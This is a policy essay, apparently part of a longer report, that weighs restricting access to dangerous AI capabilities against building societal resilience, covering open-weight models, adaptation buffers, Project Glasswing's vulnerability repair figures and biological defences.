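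A developer can also test how dangerous its model could become before releasing it. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. It trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and published the original after finding that the copy was still weaker than its best closed model. This test is more realistic than checking whether the safeguards work, because it assumes that someone will remove them. But it works only if the developer tries as hard as an attacker would and better closed models are available for comparison. No law requires Moonshot or OpenAI to take either precaution, and a rival that skips them can publish a more capable model.

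### Chinese models in American companies

American companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models, which their government would like to slow down, because the models are cheap, easy to adapt and good enough. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the House of Representatives published a report on this trend, which The Record described in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor. The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives.

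The warning about removal applies Collingridge's idea of entrenchment to a new setting, and it is a reasonable argument for acting early in the few places where a hidden flaw would do the most damage. But it concerns dependence on a foreign supplier, not misuse. If a hospital stops using Kimi, a criminal who has downloaded the model can still use it to attack the hospital.

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) also wants American alternatives, but for a different reason. He expects American developers to find better ways of removing dangerous capabilities, which others could then copy, and argues that banning open-weight models at home would leave the rest of the world using Chinese ones. He proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet performance and safety standards. If the safety standards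 were weak, the money would help spread the capabilities that chip controls are meant to delay, because a Chinese company or a criminal could download an American model as easily as Airbnb can download a Chinese one.

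## Should policy restrict access or prepare society for it?

Governments can slow the training of new AI models, but they can't recall a model after someone has published its weights. Some researchers conclude that governments should keep most people from getting the most dangerous capabilities for as long as possible. Others would put more effort into resilience, society's capacity to withstand, adapt to and recover from misuse. The case for restriction is stronger in biology than in hacking, because defences against disease take years to build and nobody can undo a pandemic. Most people in the debate want some of both. They disagree mainly about how long restrictions can last and whether anyone will use that time to prepare.

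### When limiting a capability is worth the cost

Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer responding to misuse over restricting access in advance. Police, for example, mostly investigate crimes instead of restricting everything a criminal might use, and they know much more about who did what after a crime. But responding late is little help against some weapons. Nobody has a reliable defence against a nuclear attack, so governments limit who can build nuclear weapons.

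To decide whether a restriction is justified, Anderljung and Hazell compare the harm it prevents with the legitimate use it sacrifices. In simplified form, their test is:

(total harm from misuse ÷ total value of legitimate use) × (share of misuse prevented ÷ share of legitimate use lost)

A result above one means that the restriction prevents more harm than the value it takes away from legitimate users. Suppose people make a million legitimate requests to a model, worth $1 each, and ten malicious ones that cause $10,000 of harm each. Banning the model would prevent $100,000 of harm but lose $1 million of value, for a result of 0.1. A filter that stops 90 per cent of the misuse and 1 per cent of the legitimate use would prevent $90,000 of harm and lose $10,000 of value, for a result of 9. If each malicious request caused $1 million of harm, even the ban would have a result of 10.

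The result also depends on whether attackers have an alternative. If 95 per cent of the attackers blocked by the filter switched to an open-weight model, the filter would prevent only 4.5 per cent of the misuse, and its score would fall from 9 to 0.45.

In 2021, two researchers used a drug-discovery program to look for poisons, and within hours it had listed more than 40,000 toxic molecules. Anderljung and Hazell, who use this case as an example, would offer such programs only as a hosted service, which could block the most toxic results, keep records and let approved scientists apply for exceptions. They think checks on companies that make chemicals to order would probably matter more, because the molecules are harmless until someone makes them.

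### The argument for nonproliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a broader case for restriction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that threats can deter a rival government but not a terrorist group, whose behaviour is harder to predict, so governments have to limit what terrorists can do.

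They propose three kinds of control:

- **Chips:** sellers would need licences that name each buyer, and buyers would report every resale. The chips themselves could check which country they were in and stop working without regular authorisation.
- **Weights:** developers would guard the weights of dangerous models against terrorists and disloyal employees. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect companies to keep out the most capable states, because trying would take years and drive away foreign researchers.
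- **Hosted models:** developers would detect and block malicious requests.

The argument for restricting access is most persuasive when the harm can't be repaired. A company can restore its files after a cyberattack, and a bank can refund a fraud victim. An engineered disease could keep spreading long after the attacker had stopped, and no later policy could undo the deaths. Governments usually learn to regulate a technology from its accidents, which is reasonable for cars but not for a technology whose first accident could kill millions.

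Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to cooperate to restrict access because none of them gains from better-armed terrorists. The United States worked with the Soviet Union and China on limiting nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and later helped Russia secure its weapons materials. But Chinese companies publish most of the best open-weight models, and their government has allowed it, so the United States and China evidently don't yet agree on what the dangers are.

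Two parts of the case for restricting access are weaker. Hendrycks and colleagues cite models' scores on virology tests as evidence that AI makes bioterrorism easier, but the 2025 trial with novices suggests that such scores overstate how much the models help in practice. The group also wants governments to control chips as they control enriched uranium. That could slow a company that trains models, but a terrorist needs only one server to run a finished model.

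### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that somebody would attempt one and that society isn't ready. But she rejects the conclusion that governments should try to restrict access indefinitely.

Her reason is that monitoring the most advanced models is very different from controlling a fixed level of ability. Only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, but matching an older one keeps getting cheaper. If the cost halves every six months, a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost $1 million in 40 months and $10,000 in under seven years. A government that wanted to stop anyone from training that model would have to monitor only a handful of companies at first, but would eventually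 have to monitor private individuals as well.

Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear weapon took less uranium to build each year. At first, inspectors could guard the enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

She therefore recommends making better use of the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability first appearing and its becoming widely available. Defenders can start even earlier if someone predicts the capability. A defence is ready in time if:

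warning before the capability appears + time before it spreads ≥ time needed to build the defence

Suppose a defence takes three years to build and the capability spreads six months after it first appears. Defenders then need two and a half years' warning before it appears. If developers delay the spread by another six months, defenders need only two years' warning. Toner favours short, targeted restrictions for this reason, along with research that makes forecasts more specific.

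She doesn't claim that this will always work. Defenders would have no buffer if several new threats arrived at once, or if someone discovered a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking.

In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell expect the case for restrictions to grow as AI becomes more capable. Toner expects restrictions to become harder to enforce. Both predictions are probably right, so governments may increasingly want restrictions as they become less able to maintain them.

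### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm a capability causes at a given level of spread. They divide it into avoiding dangerous uses, defending against those that happen anyway, and remedying the damage. For an attack on a power grid, avoidance includes international agreements to prosecute attackers. Defence includes using AI to find and repair flaws, and sharing information about attacks in progress. Remedies include backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid and compensation for victims.

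A society adapts by identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and checking whether it worked. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep doing this. Adaptation can be slow. Governments took decades to act against smoking after they understood the harm, whereas AI models change every few months.

Adaptation works against dangers from any source. A hospital with a generator can keep its lights on after a storm or a cyberattack, whichever AI model the attacker used. But Bernardi and colleagues suggest remedies that suit power cuts much better than pandemics. They present adaptation as a complement to restriction, and recommend releasing models in stages so that society has time to prepare.

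### Thompson against Kapoor and Narayanan

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) praises their work and accepts much of what they say about the economy, but asks what happens if they are wrong. Some technologists expect AI to start improving itself, which cars and power stations never did, and Thompson warns that it could then develop terrifying abilities very quickly.

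Kapoor and Narayanan replied in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By their account, Thompson considers AI abnormal because it acquires dangerous abilities that even its developers don't foresee. He thinks treating it as abnormal "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations", including bans on selling products deemed too dangerous. They object that he doesn't say which restrictions he wants.

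Kapoor and Narayanan consider a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on predicted instead of demonstrated harm, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of making law. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic's models did all three. It dealt with attacks that might happen, cut off customers who had done nothing wrong, and was issued by letter instead of through the normal lawmaking process.

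Critics of nonproliferation call it brittle because it relies on a single choke point. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, the whole policy could fail at once, and the damage would be worse in a country that had neglected its other defences. These critics also expect governments to keep demanding new powers. Restricting one company's model achieves little while others publish similar ones, so officials would have to license releases, then restrict open-weight models, and perhaps limit what researchers may publish or where they may travel.

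After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making information online. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. This shows that legislators can narrow a bad proposal, so one restriction need not lead to the next.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence for resilience comes from cybersecurity. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that automatically find software flaws on a scale no human could match. These programs helped defenders more than attackers, since defenders had better access to their own systems. The early internet is a less reassuring example, because teenagers brought down major websites before defences improved. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. The older programs found flaws but left the rest of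 the attack to a skilled person, whereas an AI agent can carry out much of the attack itself.

Thompson's point about surprise is a problem for both restriction and preparation, because a government can't ban an ability nobody has noticed and defenders can't design a specific defence against it. This is a reason for thorough testing before release and for general defences, such as backups and spare hospital capacity, that don't depend on predicting the threat.

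### Why software is easier to defend than people

The offence–defence balance is whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. Hendrycks and colleagues would let a dual-use technology spread freely if it favours defenders, but not if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. Whether to restrict AI therefore depends largely on which side it favours, and that differs between software and biology.

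A software company can search its own code for flaws before an attacker does. The same AI model that could help an attacker find flaws can help the company find them, and defenders who get the best model first have an advantage. Once a programmer has written a fix, the company can send it to every user at almost no cost.

But the advantage disappears if users don't install the fix. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that some power and water systems go unrepaired for years or decades. Their operators can't easily switch them off, the original developer may have gone out of business, or a new version may not work with the other equipment. Improvements in AI may therefore make an updated web browser safer but a water treatment plant easier to attack.

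The human body can't be updated remotely like software. When a new disease appears, scientists have to identify it, then develop, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine while the disease spreads. Defenders also don't know in advance which disease an attacker would choose. The first covid vaccines were developed exceptionally quickly, but regulators still authorised them about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. By then, covid had killed about 1.5 million people, according to official counts.

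A biological attack is much harder to carry out than a cyberattack, but also harder to stop once it succeeds. Kapoor and Narayanan would make one even harder to carry out by tracking dangerous materials and screening DNA orders. Good defences have to begin before anyone is ill, either by blocking the attacker's supplies or by building equipment that works against many diseases.

### What defenders did with seven months

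Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026, shows how defenders use a buffer. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview and also used its models to search open-source software for flaws. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, so Anthropic's figures for 2 November show what defenders had achieved by about the end of the buffer.

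The security company VulnCheck and Anthropic counted the repairs differently. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's count of the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. On its own dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted every reported flaw for which the software's maintainers had released a fix, whether or not they had replied. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives the September figures for comparison.

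| | VulnCheck's count | Anthropic's count |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed by 2 November | 217 | 629 |
| Reported but not fixed | 4,866 | 4,458 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 4% | 12% |
| Fixes added since early September | 15 | 208 |
| Time to fix the rest at that pace | 50 years or more | 3 to 4 years |

Anthropic's count is probably closer to the number of flaws that have a fix, because maintainers sometimes release fixes without announcing them. Even by that count, maintainers fix only about 100 flaws a month. They would have to work more than six times as fast to clear the list in seven months, and about eleven times as fast to clear it in four. Anthropic also cautions that a released fix may not be widely installed.

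The list overstates the danger in some ways. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 reports published by early November, the curl project had found that 19 were not security flaws, had confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5 per cent of a set of flaws as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws it identified as credited to Anthropic. VulnCheck sells information about flaws and Anthropic sells the model that finds them, so neither is a neutral judge.

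The ledger also leaves out some of the project's successes. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without appearing in it. Large companies with paid security teams may therefore have used the buffer well while maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, fell behind.

Much of the delay came before maintainers could begin work. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes this to a shortage of people to check the findings. The new service lets maintainers request scans and check the results themselves. They get reports sooner but have more work to do.

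AI can't yet do most of the repairs without supervision. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, researchers at the password company 1Password, asked two leading models to repair six serious software flaws under a range of conditions. They report in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that few of the repairs fully worked. The models often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or changed how the program behaved. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and newer models may do better.

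Publishing a fix can also help attackers. Epoch AI found in October that an open-weight model could turn published fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users received the update.

Having more people work on repairs would help, as would having more time. At 100 fixes a month, restricting a model for another six months would allow about 600 more fixes. Doubling the rate of repair for six months would add the same number without keeping anyone from using the model. A Lawfare article similarly argues that a buffer period provides time but not a plan for using it, and calls for tools that defenders with few resources can use.

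### What biology could do with one year, or five

The buffer period in biology may already have begun. In 2025, Toner thought that models were close enough to helping novices make known pathogens to justify starting work on defences. The trial with novices suggests that she may have been early, but defences that take five years to build are more likely to be ready in time if work starts soon.

She suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, improving the detection of outbreaks, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many diseases. Cleaner indoor air would also slow the spread of airborne diseases. The table gives rough estimates of what a determined government could do if it started now and had the money.

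| Defence | Within one year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Enforce existing rules and extend them to private customers | Cover most suppliers worldwide |
| Protective equipment | Store good masks for health workers and other essential staff | Store enough for most workers and keep factories ready |
| Detection | Test waste water and travellers at more sites | Run a permanent network that can spot unfamiliar diseases |
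| Clean air | Put filters in hospitals and care homes | Improve ventilation in many schools and offices |
| Vaccines and drugs | Reserve factory space and plan trials | Have factories ready, and perhaps some drugs that work against whole families of viruses |

The one-year measures mostly involve buying or extending something that already exists. The five-year measures involve construction, research and changes to millions of buildings, and some could fail. Scientists have been trying to make a universal flu vaccine for decades, for example.

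Even measures that should take one year can take longer. The new American screening policy will take full effect in October 2027, about two and a half years after Toner's warning, and even then it won't cover private customers. A buffer of four to seven months would be far too short for almost everything in the table. Defenders in biology therefore need either much earlier warning or a restriction that lasts for years.

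### Where the two sides agree

The two sides want several of the same policies. Hendrycks and colleagues cite DNA screening as a model for AI companies to follow, while Toner, like Kapoor and Narayanan, counts it as part of resilience. It is both a restriction and a form of resilience, since it limits access to DNA to protect society from what someone might do with knowledge from an AI model.

Early access for defenders also has wide support. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages, and Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing important, though not enough by itself. Testing before release has similar support. Hendrycks and colleagues criticise those who oppose compulsory testing for dangerous abilities, and Kapoor and Narayanan think voluntary tests could give defenders more time if governments run them well.

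Toner suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation want only delays of a year or two. If so, they could agree with supporters of resilience on most decisions about individual models. They would still disagree about permanent controls, such as licences for every capable open-weight model.

### How long restrictions last, and who uses the time

Whether a permanent control makes sense depends partly on how long it can hold. Hendrycks and colleagues cite nuclear weapons, where controls have held for decades, while Toner, like Kapoor and Narayanan, cites AI models, where open-weight developers catch up within months. On hacking, the record so far supports Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan. In biology, a restriction could last longer if it applied to the DNA an attacker has to buy, because suppliers can refuse any new order. Keeping dangerous biological knowledge out of open-weight models could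 also help, but only if nearly all the leading developers did it.

The other disagreement is about whether anyone will use the time a restriction provides to build defences. If nobody does, the restriction only postpones the harm. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has a poor record on resilience, which requires Congress to provide money and many agencies to work together. A president can restrict a company with a single order, which helps explain why restriction is tempting. But the government's poor record is also a problem for their own proposal, because a government that can't organise defences during a restriction is unlikely to organise them without one.

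A government could make this harder to ignore by attaching to every restriction a list of defences, each with a deadline and a person responsible for it. Anthropic's ledger had faults, but it let outsiders see within months that repairs were falling behind. Similar public records for hospitals, water companies and pandemic stockpiles would show whether a longer restriction was likely to achieve anything.
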